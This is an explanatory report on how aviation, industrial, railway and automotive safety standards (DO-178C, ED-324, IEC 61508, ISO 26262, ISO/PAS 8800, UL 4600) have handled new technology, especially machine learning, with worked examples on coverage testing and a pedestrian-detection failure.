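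The clearest example is the sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had not changed it from the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect it, so the rule's focus on changes and the areas they affect directed attention away from it. But MCAS depended on the sensor, so the team recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change".

It also found no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support the safety improvements in newer rules. The guidance on when a change is large enough to need a new certificate focused on major structural changes and did not count changes in software or the crew's role as substantial. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX qualified as a derivative of the earlier aircraft, which was a reasonable conclusion under the guidance they had.

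Extension did cause this gap, because each amendment relied on earlier approvals and nobody had to reassess the whole aircraft. But the amended certificate was only one of several problems. Boeing's engineers designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later modified it for low speeds, but they did not consistently update the safety assessments. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also heard reports of undue pressure on Boeing employees who made certification decisions on the FAA's behalf. A new certificate would have brought more of the aircraft under current rules but would not have guaranteed an up-to-date assessment of MCAS.

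Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It directed the FAA to revise the process for amended certificates so that staff evaluate changes in the context of the whole aircraft, and to define the rule's key terms. The act also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical design information. After two years, it would bar the FAA from certifying a new airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to problems. Two more versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval as the deadline approached, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them while requiring other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. Even after the crashes, lawmakers let Boeing keep the older alerting design, partly so that pilots would find the same arrangement on every version.

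A regulator can also leave a gap by neither extending nor rewriting a rule, and some of the FAA's rules were out of date. The review team urged the FAA to adopt changes to its main system safety regulation, 25.1309, that an advisory group had recommended in 2001. The FAA adopted them in 2024.

### What the safety record can show

These gaps must be weighed against an excellent safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. The claim made during the work on DO-178C was narrower, covering only deaths caused by level A software up to 2010.

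Whether the broader claim is true depends on what counts as a software failure. If it means that a program did something its requirements did not allow, the MAX crashes are not clear counterexamples. The published findings describe flaws in the design of MCAS, the assumptions behind it and the way people assessed it, and they describe MCAS as responding to a false reading. But if a software failure includes any case in which software behaves dangerously, the claim is hard to defend.

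The narrow definition also makes the record look better than it should. When certified software follows a bad requirement and an accident results, investigators can attribute the accident to the system design, which DO-178C does not cover. The record may therefore be good evidence that developers implement requirements correctly, but much weaker evidence that the standards as a whole keep aircraft safe.

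Graydon and Holloway (2015) reported on a May 2014 workshop about how researchers could test whether software safety standards work. They concluded that little was known about this, or even about what "work" should mean. A standard might reduce uncertainty about how software will behave, or help developers avoid particular mistakes. It might also teach good practice, keep incompetent companies out of the industry, or simply give regulators a reason to insist on a safer design. Each possibility would need a different study. Some participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared.

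A good safety record does not settle whether following the standard makes aircraft safer. Careful companies may both follow the standard and build safe aircraft, and the care may be what matters. Companies have also used different editions, and some assessors have applied them more strictly than others. Graydon and Holloway add that many systems have not been in use long enough for anyone to measure how often very rare failures occur. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, an analyst would need about 3 billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

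This uncertainty gives some support to each side. Graydon and Holloway warn that if nobody knows why a standard works, a seemingly harmless change in practice could disrupt whatever keeps people safe. That is a good reason to be careful about rewriting DO-178C, but also a reason to doubt that a familiar core will keep working when a supplement applies it to something new. They note that a standard may suit older systems better than new ones with more complex processors, closer connections between systems or more autonomy, and we cannot learn this in advance from the older systems' accident record.

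## Why does machine learning not fit aviation's standards, and what is being added?

DO-178C assumes that people write detailed requirements, turn them into code and can trace one to the other. In machine learning, engineers choose the general form of a model and collect examples, but an algorithm sets the numbers that determine what the model does. In a neural network, these numbers are called weights, and there may be millions.

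The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE began by checking existing standards against this way of working, in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) summarise the committee's conclusion that traditional methods cannot provide enough confidence on their own. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics company Collins Aerospace.

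### Requirements and traceability

Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, so crews rely on a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and load. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates take-off weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, had no formula linking these readings to weight, so it could not write a requirement specifying the correct output for each input. Instead, it required the average error to stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight.

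For a five-tonne helicopter, an average error of 3% is 150 kg. That limit would allow nineteen perfect estimates and one wrong by 1,000 kg, because their average error would be 50 kg. A conventional requirement, such as replacing any rudder angle above 25 degrees with 25, applies to every input, so a single counterexample shows that the software has failed.

Traceability fails for a related reason. In conventional software, tracing requirements to code and back reveals missing functions and code that no requirement calls for. But Cofer (2023) points out that no layer, neuron or weight in a network represents a design choice traceable to a specific requirement. The lines of code don't represent such choices either, since they only carry out the arithmetic.

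### Full coverage from one test

DO-178C requires more structural coverage at higher assurance levels. Level D requires none. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program, and at level B every decision must also come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

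Suppose a program takes some action if "(A and B) or C" is true. A can affect the result only when B is true and C is false, so the engineer fixes B and C at those values and switches A. Likewise, B matters only when A is true and C is false. C matters only when A and B are not both true. Some of the tests can serve for more than one condition, which leaves four:

| Test | A | B | C | (A and B) or C |
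|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True |
| 2 | False | True | False | False |
| 3 | True | False | False | False |
| 4 | True | False | True | True |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The result changes in each pair. Testing every combination would take eight tests. For a decision with ten separate conditions, the minimum is usually 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

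These tests are good at finding ordinary programming mistakes. If the programmer forgot B and wrote "A or C", test 3 would give the wrong answer. If the programmer added an "or D" that no requirement calls for, the tests derived from the requirements would never show D changing the result, and someone would have to explain what D was for.

Now take a tiny neural network that is supposed to report how far apart two sensor readings are, where each reading is between 0 and 10. It has three neurons. Each one calculates a sum and passes it on if it is above zero, or passes on zero if it is not:

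- Neuron 1 calculates the first reading minus the second.
- Neuron 2 calculates the second reading minus the first.
- Neuron 3 adds the two readings and subtracts 10.

The network's output is neuron 1 plus neuron 2, minus 0.6 times neuron 3. The first two neurons alone would give the right answer. The third is a fault that training might fail to remove if the examples included few cases where both readings were high.

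| Readings | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 and 6 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The program that runs this network is a short loop that applies the same few lines of code to each neuron in turn. A test with readings of 4 and 1 runs every line. In that test, the decision "is the sum above zero?" is true for neuron 1 and false for the others. Because the decision has only one condition, this one test achieves full coverage even by the level A measure. A second test, with readings of 1 and 4, also gives the right answer. But with readings of 9 and 6, the network wrongly reports that the sensors agree.

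If a programmer had written the same fault by hand, it would probably have been a separate branch that runs when the readings add up to more than 10. Neither of the first two tests would have entered that branch, so the coverage report would have listed it as untested. In the network, the fault is a few numbers in a table, which coverage tools do not examine.

An engineer could still test this small network thoroughly. But the helicopter estimator takes 350 numbers at a time, and even if each had only ten possible values, there would be 10<sup>350</sup> combinations, too many to test. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite a finding that one randomly chosen input covered all of a network's code. They conclude that developers can meet the coverage objectives but need other ways to look for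 unintended behaviour.

### How far the existing standard stretches

Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless argued that developers could certify a level D network without a new standard. Engineers would train the network before software development begins and hand it over as a set of low-level requirements, much as the model-based supplement allows for a design model. Nobody can review or trace those requirements in the usual way, but level D doesn't require this, because the objectives for low-level requirements apply only at level C and above.

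*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) applied this approach one assurance level higher, treating trained networks as low-level requirements and using tests of the networks as evidence that they complied with the high-level ones. This keeps the text of DO-178C intact but changes what the evidence means. Normally, a reviewer reads a detailed requirement and judges whether it is right, whereas tests of a network sample its behaviour without revealing the reasons for it.

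### The draft standard

The committee is still revising its draft, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, so details may change.

Engineers first define a machine learning constituent, which combines one or more models with the data processing needed to run them and is assured as a single unit. For the weight estimator, it includes the network, the steps that scale its inputs and outputs, and a check for inputs outside its permitted range. System engineers and safety assessors work largely as before down to the level of the constituent.

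Aviation engineers often draw development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. The draft puts two Vs side by side, making a W. In the first, engineers design and train the model. In the second, they build it into software or hardware that can run on the aircraft.

The first V begins with requirements for the constituent, including its operational design domain, which is the range of conditions it must handle. Valot and colleagues defined this domain by setting limits on each flight parameter, and required the constituent to mark its estimate as invalid when an input falls outside the domain. They also set limits on numerical errors and required the calculation to take less than a millisecond.

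The next step is data management, which has no real counterpart in DO-178C. Engineers set quality criteria for the data, collect and prepare it, and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing. They use the validation set to compare versions of the model during development and keep the test set for the final check. The data partly takes the place of the detailed requirements used in conventional software, so omitting a kind of flight from the data can have the same effect as omitting a requirement.

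Engineers then train the model and verify it on data it has not seen. Valot and colleagues required a test set large enough to give a 99% probability that the error across the whole domain is within 5% of the measured value. A model with a measured error of 3% could therefore have a true average error of up to 3.15%. The calculation is valid only if the test flights are representative of later ones, and more data of the same kind cannot establish that they are.

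These steps make up what EASA calls learning assurance. Developers must find and correct errors in training and show, with adequate confidence, that the constituent meets its requirements, performs adequately on new data (generalisation) and tolerates disturbances (robustness). EASA also asks applicants to set numerical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it.

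### The hand-over to DO-178C

A trained model exists inside a training framework, which is usually unsuitable for an aircraft computer. Before the second V, engineers therefore write a model description, which lists the model's operations, their order and the weights, and omits anything needed only for training. Software engineers implement the description under DO-178C, which stays unchanged, and hardware engineers use the corresponding hardware standard, DO-254.

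The deployed model may give slightly different answers from the trained one because computers round numbers, and doing additions in a different order changes the rounding. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, worked out how much difference engineers can accept. For average error, the rule is:

error of deployed model ≤ error of trained model + largest difference between the two models' outputs

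If the limit is 3% and the trained model achieves 2.8% on the test data, the deployed model will also pass on that data as long as none of its outputs differs from the trained model's by more than 0.2% of the maximum take-off weight. For the weight estimator, the team was stricter and required the two models' outputs to be identical to the last bit.

The two standards were still difficult to connect. The team found it unclear how the constituent's requirements relate to the high-level requirements in DO-178C, so it treated them as the same. It also stored the weights as parameter data items, the separate configuration tables that DO-178C allows, so that engineers could retrain the model without changing the code.

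Dmitriev and colleagues had ruled out that use of parameter data items because they read DO-178C as requiring developers to verify all the behaviour that results from such a file, which they considered impossible for a large network. The helicopter team relies on exact copying and statistical checks. If DO-178C stays unchanged, assessors must decide whether those checks are an adequate substitute for complete verification.

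### An added layer

The draft has its own objectives and does not amend DO-178C section by section, so it is not a supplement. It also covers models built into hardware and ground systems for air traffic control, which a supplement to DO-178C alone could not do. Bezzecchi and colleagues compare it to DO-297, the standard for computers that several aircraft functions share, which also sits between system and software standards.

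The draft leaves existing standards in force and lets companies keep their approved processes for everything outside the constituent, so it is not a rewrite either. Inside the constituent, however, engineers no longer have to assume that people specified the detailed behaviour. The committee has in effect replaced one of DO-178C's main assumptions for a limited part of the system, without revising the document.

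The first issue covers only supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), and the training must finish before the model goes into service. It leaves information security and human factors to separate work. It applies only up to level C, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the members have not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. Stopping at level C also postpones the hardest part of the coverage problem, because that level requires only that tests run every statement.

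### A moving publication date

The committee started work in June 2019. In February 2024, SAE Update (2024) described the first issue as a "minimum viable product" and reported strong support from regulators. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, still produced about 1,800 comments.

In mid-2025, EUROCAE's target for ED-324 was 31 December 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE moved it to June 2026 in a presentation that August, and EUROCAE's annual report later gave the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and gives the committee's next meeting as 7 December 2026. If the committee finishes by the end of 2026, the first issue will have taken seven and a half years, slightly longer than DO-178C took.

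The same page gives 30 June 2027 as the target for a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Reports with worked use cases and supporting information are due on the same date. A second issue covering more techniques is supposed to follow, but the page lists no date for it.

### EASA writes the framework first

EASA and the FAA agree that existing methods leave a gap, but they have approached it in different orders. EASA began by publishing general expectations. Its first concept paper, in December 2021, covered AI that assists people, which EASA calls Level 1. The second, in March 2024, added Level 2, in which people and AI work together. These levels describe the human role and are separate from assurance levels A to E.

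The concept papers are not binding, but EASA can apply their objectives to a project through a certification review item. For now, EASA accepts only offline supervised learning and excludes constituents that contain items at level A or B. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) and Level 3, where a human may be remote or absent. EASA is therefore drafting guidance on techniques that the first issue of ED-324 will not cover.

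EASA's first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn this approach into formal specifications and apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. The agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal would create a new framework for all aviation sectors, limit how critical an AI system may be, and ban continuous learning in safety-related systems. The second proposal, which Ryan reported was still to come in September 2026, will connect the framework to existing aviation rules.

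This approach shows applicants early what EASA will expect. It also makes the timetable more fragile, because the proposal refers to the draft of ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that EASA was worried that the standard might not be ready in time for the agency's rules.

### The FAA starts with applications

The FAA began slightly later and has worked project by project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency's 2024 roadmap has applicants use existing certification processes except where those are clearly inadequate, and start with low-risk functions. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and concentrates on learned AI. The agency puts new questions into issue papers for each project.

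The FAA prefers existing processes in its roadmap, but its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance." The agency wants to learn from real applications what should replace it.

The best-known application is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a white paper describing the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how the network can comply at level D. The issue paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which are minimum standards for aircraft equipment.

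Kyle Ford of Collins explains in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) that the function offered no new capability and that the company chose it to test the certification path. Working through that path with the FAA took more than a year. Ford sees no need to "reinvent assurance", because engineers can verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however they implemented it.

The approval shows that a neural network can be approved under the existing system, but this was an easy case. A pilot can ignore bad advice about altitude. Engineers could presumably use the original algorithm to calculate the right answer for any input, which the helicopter team could not do. Level D does not call for detailed requirements or structural coverage, so the project did not test the parts of DO-178C that fit machine learning worst.

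Relying on issue papers also creates work later, as when the DO-178C committee had to combine years of separate papers on new programming techniques. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the agencies to publish more detailed papers on common uses of AI, so that applicants know what to expect. They also warn that companies may have to certify the same system twice if the two agencies' requirements do not converge. Their employers would pay for the second certification, which gives them an interest in the issue, but the risk is realistic for products sold on both sides of the Atlantic.

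### Process or product

The FAA has a more basic objection to ED-324, which is that it concentrates on how developers build a model and gives too little attention to evaluating the finished one. At meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and support with evidence:

- **Precision:** how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
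- **Behaviour:** what the model does both inside and outside its intended domain.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of error when the model is in use.
- **Confidence:** how much statistical trust the output deserves.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data covers all valid inputs.

In its August 2025 presentation, the committee said the draft takes a "performance-based approach", and the weight estimator's requirements include several of these characteristics. The disagreement is therefore partly about emphasis. It also continues the argument from the work on DO-178C, when Martyn Thomas wanted evidence about the delivered system and Gérard Ladier thought assurance had to come from the development process.

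How much developers should rely on testing the finished model probably depends on the assurance level. Aviation usually limits the major failures associated with level C to about one in 100,000 flight hours, which is roughly the lowest rate that testing can convincingly demonstrate, according to Penny and colleagues. At levels C and D, tests might therefore provide much of the evidence, if they represent real operations well enough. The limit for catastrophic failures, which applies at level A, is 10,000 times stricter, so developers would need other evidence there. There is no agreement yet on what that evidence should be.

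The FAA is sponsoring research on that harder case. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report by GE, uses Overarching Properties, an approach that evaluates whether a product has a few general qualities, such as correctly doing what its users need, instead of using a fixed list of process objectives. Another US report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), reviewed assurance methods over three years and recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It also examined run-time assurance, in which a separate monitor checks the system during operation and can intervene when it behaves unsafely.

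## How have industrial and automotive safety standards taken in new technology?

Chemical plants, factories and railways rely on a family of standards derived from IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for any system in which electronics protect people from a dangerous machine or process. The software part first appeared in 1998. IEC (2010) is the second edition, and a third is almost finished. Carmakers have their own standard based on the same approach, and have added two more documents to it since 2019.

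### From a hazard to a list of techniques

Suppose pressure in a chemical reactor would reach a dangerous level once every 10 years if nothing stopped it, and the company will tolerate one explosion every 50,000 years. An automatic shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times the plant needs it. That limit determines the system's safety integrity level (SIL), a rating from 1 to 4 that serves much the same purpose as aviation's assurance levels. The standard uses one scale for functions that a plant rarely needs, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions in frequent or constant use.

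| Level | Rarely needed: chance of failing when needed | Frequent or constant use: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

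The reactor's shutdown system needs SIL 3. Developers may not set a target stricter than the table's bottom row for a single system. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft general requirements for the third edition, those limits are what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. The hourly limit matches aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures.

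Engineers can estimate how often a valve or a circuit board will wear out. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in the design, and the draft acknowledges that nobody can generally put a probability on such mistakes. Testing doesn't solve this at the higher levels because, as in aviation, it would take far too long. The standard therefore lets developers claim to have met the target if they have met all the standard's requirements, which include tables of software techniques graded by how strongly they are recommended at each level.

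Developers rely heavily on these tables to argue that their software is safe. If they build software in a new way that is incompatible with the recommended techniques, they lose the basis for claiming a SIL, even if the product works well.

### How a change reaches each industry

Committees for individual industries adapt the general standard to their own equipment. *AI at work* (2021) gives IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery as examples. It also describes a layer below the general machinery standards, made up of separate documents for particular kinds of machine.

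A change in IEC 61508 does not automatically apply to the standards based on it. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British standards body BSI's notice of the draft software part, includes the rule that IEC 61508's requirements apply in another committee's standard only if that committee refers to them or includes them. Each committee therefore has to start its own revision, consult its members and hold its own votes, and a machine-specific standard may have to wait until the one above it is revised.

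Updating railway standards for AI could take several years. The European railway software standard, EN 50716, dates from 2023. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* contains a draft amendment on AI from April 2026, which is planned for publication in April 2027. Under the proposed timetable, national bodies would then have up to three years to withdraw conflicting standards, so old rules could remain in use until about 2030.

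The amendment will have taken all that time to add guidance but no new technical requirements. The railway committee explains that there are no mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI that it could refer to. It lists four problems that no technique, existing or under development, can be relied on to solve: making the training data complete enough, verifying the trained software, checking that it has learned the right function, and dealing with adversarial attacks and the model's lack of causal understanding. The amendment also clarifies that the table discouraging AI applies to software running in the railway system, not directly to the tools developers use to write or test that software. Developers can therefore use AI tools more confidently, but the amendment does not settle whether a signalling system can include AI.

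Updates to the parent standard, IEC 61508, can be just as slow. Several statements in its software part seemed to rule out object-oriented languages. IEC (2025) addressed this with a report on how developers could justify using them, 14 years after the aviation industry published its object-oriented supplement. The report is meant to be read with the software part and replaces none of it.

Requirements published in a companion document can later be added to the core standard. According to IEC (2026), the third edition of the software part incorporates the requirements of a 2016 specification and extends them to higher levels. Publishing them separately let developers use them for ten years before the core standard included them, though developers had to consult two documents during that time.

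### What IEC 61508 does about AI

The second edition does mention AI. Its table of techniques for designing software architecture includes AI-based fault correction, in which an AI system helps deal with faults during operation. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that the standard does not recommend this technique at SIL 2 or above, because it may make software harder to understand, predict, verify and test. A developer may still use it at those levels, but has to justify doing so to an assessor.

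The entry strictly covers only AI-based fault correction, but *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* and *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) both treat it as the standard's position on AI in general. A neural network that recognises people near a machine does not correct software faults, so it falls outside the entry's strict scope. But assessors had no other text on AI to apply, and the reasons against AI-based fault correction also apply to most neural networks. People appear to have extended the entry by interpretation, without a committee decision.

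In 2022, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, wrote that IEC 61508 contained "no usable information" on AI and that the revision then under way made no provision for it either. Their article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, was written for KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work.

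The committee has since changed course. Its 2025 draft divides AI into three classes:

- **Class I:** developers can use existing functional safety techniques throughout, so the standard applies as it is.
- **Class II:** existing techniques are not fully sufficient, so developers must also meet the requirements of a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.
- **Class III:** existing techniques do not work. The draft's general requirements cover the hardware that runs such AI, but do not include the AI itself among the software they apply to.

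The draft was inconsistent on this last point. Its software part listed class III alongside the other classes, in a garbled sentence that does not make clear what developers of class III systems should do.

Voting on the final text of the general and software parts closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). IEC (2026) describes the new treatment of AI as a clarification of scope, with references to outside guidance. IEC's list of ten significant changes to the software part includes new rules on support tools and regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change), but nothing on AI. The committee has therefore revised the core standard after 16 years but left the technical requirements for AI to another document.

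### Classes, usage levels and an unfinished specification

The classes come from a joint project between AI and functional safety specialists. The project's first product was ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization.) The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It gives advice but sets no requirements.

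TR 5469 combines the three classes with six usage levels based on what the AI does. The highest level, A1, covers AI that makes automated decisions within a safety function. The lowest, D, covers AI that is outside the safety function and that engineers have separated from it well enough that the AI cannot affect the function.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to an AI that predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread and displays the result to the plant's operators. A separate emergency shutdown system, running on conventional logic, carries out the safety function. The paper therefore places the AI at level D, where existing safety measures are enough and the model can be updated during operation.

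This design avoids the hardest questions about verifying the model, and it is probably the right choice for a plant with a simple, reliable way to shut down. But the team cannot count the AI's predictions towards the risk reduction that the shutdown system must achieve. The design also won't work everywhere, because a conventional system can compare a gas reading with a limit but has no comparably simple way to recognise a pedestrian.

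Steimers and Bömer criticised both parts of the scheme while it was in draft. The usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is, so AI in a small conveyor and AI in a large press could get the same level. The classes depend on whether existing or future standards can handle a technology, not on its features. They found this circular, since the project existed because existing standards did not address AI. An unchanged network could also move from class III to class II when a committee publishes new methods. That is a weakness if engineers want to use the class to judge how risky a model is, but it lets committees admit new kinds of AI without rewriting the scope.

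TS 22440, the specification that the draft relies on for class II, will have three parts covering requirements, guidance and worked examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's notice for the first part, states that developers should use it together with existing functional safety standards. It therefore supplements existing standards, as ED-324 does in aviation.

ISO/IEC began the project for the first part in May 2024. Voting on a committee draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, and the consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026) was still presenting the series as a draft at the end of June. The final vote on IEC 61508 may therefore have closed before the specification it needs for class II was ready. If the final text keeps the draft's rule, companies with class II systems will have to wait for TS 22440 or work from a draft of it. EASA's proposal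 has a similar problem because it refers to ED-324, which is unfinished.

In a message to a mailing list for safety specialists, Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, explained why engineers want such rules. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, expected that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk after an accident. In future, an engineer might instead have to justify leaving out AI that could have prevented one. A standard that only discourages AI protects the first engineer's company from a bad decision but doesn't address the second case.

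### Three documents for cars

ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018, applies the functional safety approach to road vehicles. Developers identify hazards, set safety goals and give each goal an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, the most demanding. Requirements derived from a goal inherit its level. Part 6 of the standard rates software methods for each level as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*).

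*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* observed in 2022 that ISO 26262 was the only safety standard its authors knew of that allowed AI, and that it did so only by not mentioning AI. Car developers therefore had more freedom than the table in IEC 61508 gave machine builders, but no more guidance, and they still had to decide how to apply methods meant for hand-written software to a trained model.

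ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But even without AI, a car can cause harm when every part works as designed, because the design isn't good enough for the situation. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this kind of harm. It was first published in 2019 and again in 2022, and includes an annex on machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ranks below a full international standard.

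In a presentation to a European Space Agency conference, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, summarised the documents as questions, roughly as follows:

| Document | Question for the developer |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Have we correctly built the function we specified? |
| ISO 21448 | Is the function we specified safe enough, given the limits of its parts? |
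| ISO/PAS 8800 | Can people trust the AI system's decisions? |

ISO/PAS 8800 differs from its predecessors most in the evidence it calls for. It states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would guarantee an acceptably low risk from AI, and instead gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project. After extending a standard that used graded tables of methods, the car industry arrived at something close to the safety case that Holloway and Thomas had wanted for aviation software in 2005.

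### A pedestrian the camera misses

A hypothetical car brakes automatically when a neural network detects a pedestrian in its camera images. The developers require the network to detect the pedestrian in at least 99.5% of 10,000 test images. It misses 20, so it scores 99.8% and passes. However, only 20 of the images show a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road at dusk, and the network misses 12 of those. One evening, the car approaches a pedestrian in these conditions and does not brake. Investigators find that the camera, computer and code all worked as designed.

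**IEC 61508 and TR 5469** would not normally govern the car, because cars have their own standard. In a factory vehicle with the same camera, the network would be at usage level A1, because it makes decisions within the safety function, and probably in class II or III. An assessor might reject it at SIL 2 or above, or ask for a conventional safeguard, such as a radar that stops the vehicle for any large object.

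Under ISO 26262, the investigators would look for a fault and find none, because the network met its requirement and the software ran it correctly. The miss would have counted as a failure if the requirement had been to detect every pedestrian, but no developer could honestly have promised that.

ISO 21448 treats a camera's failure to detect a person in dark clothing at dusk as a performance limitation. Developers should look for conditions in which the camera performs badly before they sell the car. If they identified this one, they could add another sensor or reduce the car's speed in poor light.

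ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on the network and the evidence about it. Developers might claim that the network detects pedestrians in all the lighting the car will meet. A reviewer could then ask for results in each kind of lighting and find that the results for one kind come from only 20 images, with a 60% failure rate. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* had already warned against simply counting a model's errors, because some errors matter far more than others.

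The three car documents together cover this accident better than any one of them would, but the miss could still go unaddressed because the work is split between teams. The network's misses are not independent, because a dark coat that is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next. If the braking team learns only that the network misses a person in one image in 500, it might treat the misses as independent, put the chance of missing the same person in ten images in a row at about one in 10<sup>27</sup>, and reasonably conclude that the car is safe. The network team knows which images the network failed on, and the braking team knows how many misses in a row are dangerous. Unless someone compares the two, each team can do its own work correctly without either noticing the danger.

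More fundamentally, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 both depend on someone thinking of pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk, or finding them in the data. If nobody does, the developers can complete every document and the vehicle can still fail to detect such a pedestrian.

### Starting again, and redefining safety

UL 4600 is a goal-based standard written from scratch for autonomous vehicles, so the developer has to argue that the vehicle is safe enough, whatever the source of the danger. In the pedestrian example, nobody would first have to decide whether the miss was a fault, a performance limitation or an AI error. The same argument would cover the network's 20 misses and the braking team's assumption about them, so an assessor would be more likely to notice that they conflict.

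A new standard would still depend on someone imagining the right situation. An assessor could accept a persuasive argument that left out dusk, whereas a prescriptive standard could at least require tests in poor light. UL 4600's main advantage in this example is therefore that it avoids divisions between documents.

Koopman and Widen, who write about the safety of autonomous vehicles, make a more fundamental objection: the existing standards inherited too narrow a definition of safety. TR 5469 takes that definition from IEC 61508, which defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. An engineer can apply this definition to a whole fleet by adding up the expected harm.

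In the pedestrian example, suppose the car injures fewer people overall than human drivers do, but most of those it injures are road workers and others out at dusk in dark clothing. The total number of injuries has fallen, but this group may face more danger than before. Adding another document on AI would not correct this if developers still judged success by the total.

The definition leaves some room for a remedy, because TR 5469 describes tolerable risk as a level that people accept in a given context. A regulator could decide that concentrating harm on one group is intolerable, even if total harm falls. That would extend the standard by interpretation, without changing the definition. But the definition doesn't require anyone to check how harm is distributed, so a developer could overlook this without breaking a rule. Koopman and Widen's objection is therefore stronger as a criticism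 of how engineers are likely to apply the definition than of what its wording allows.

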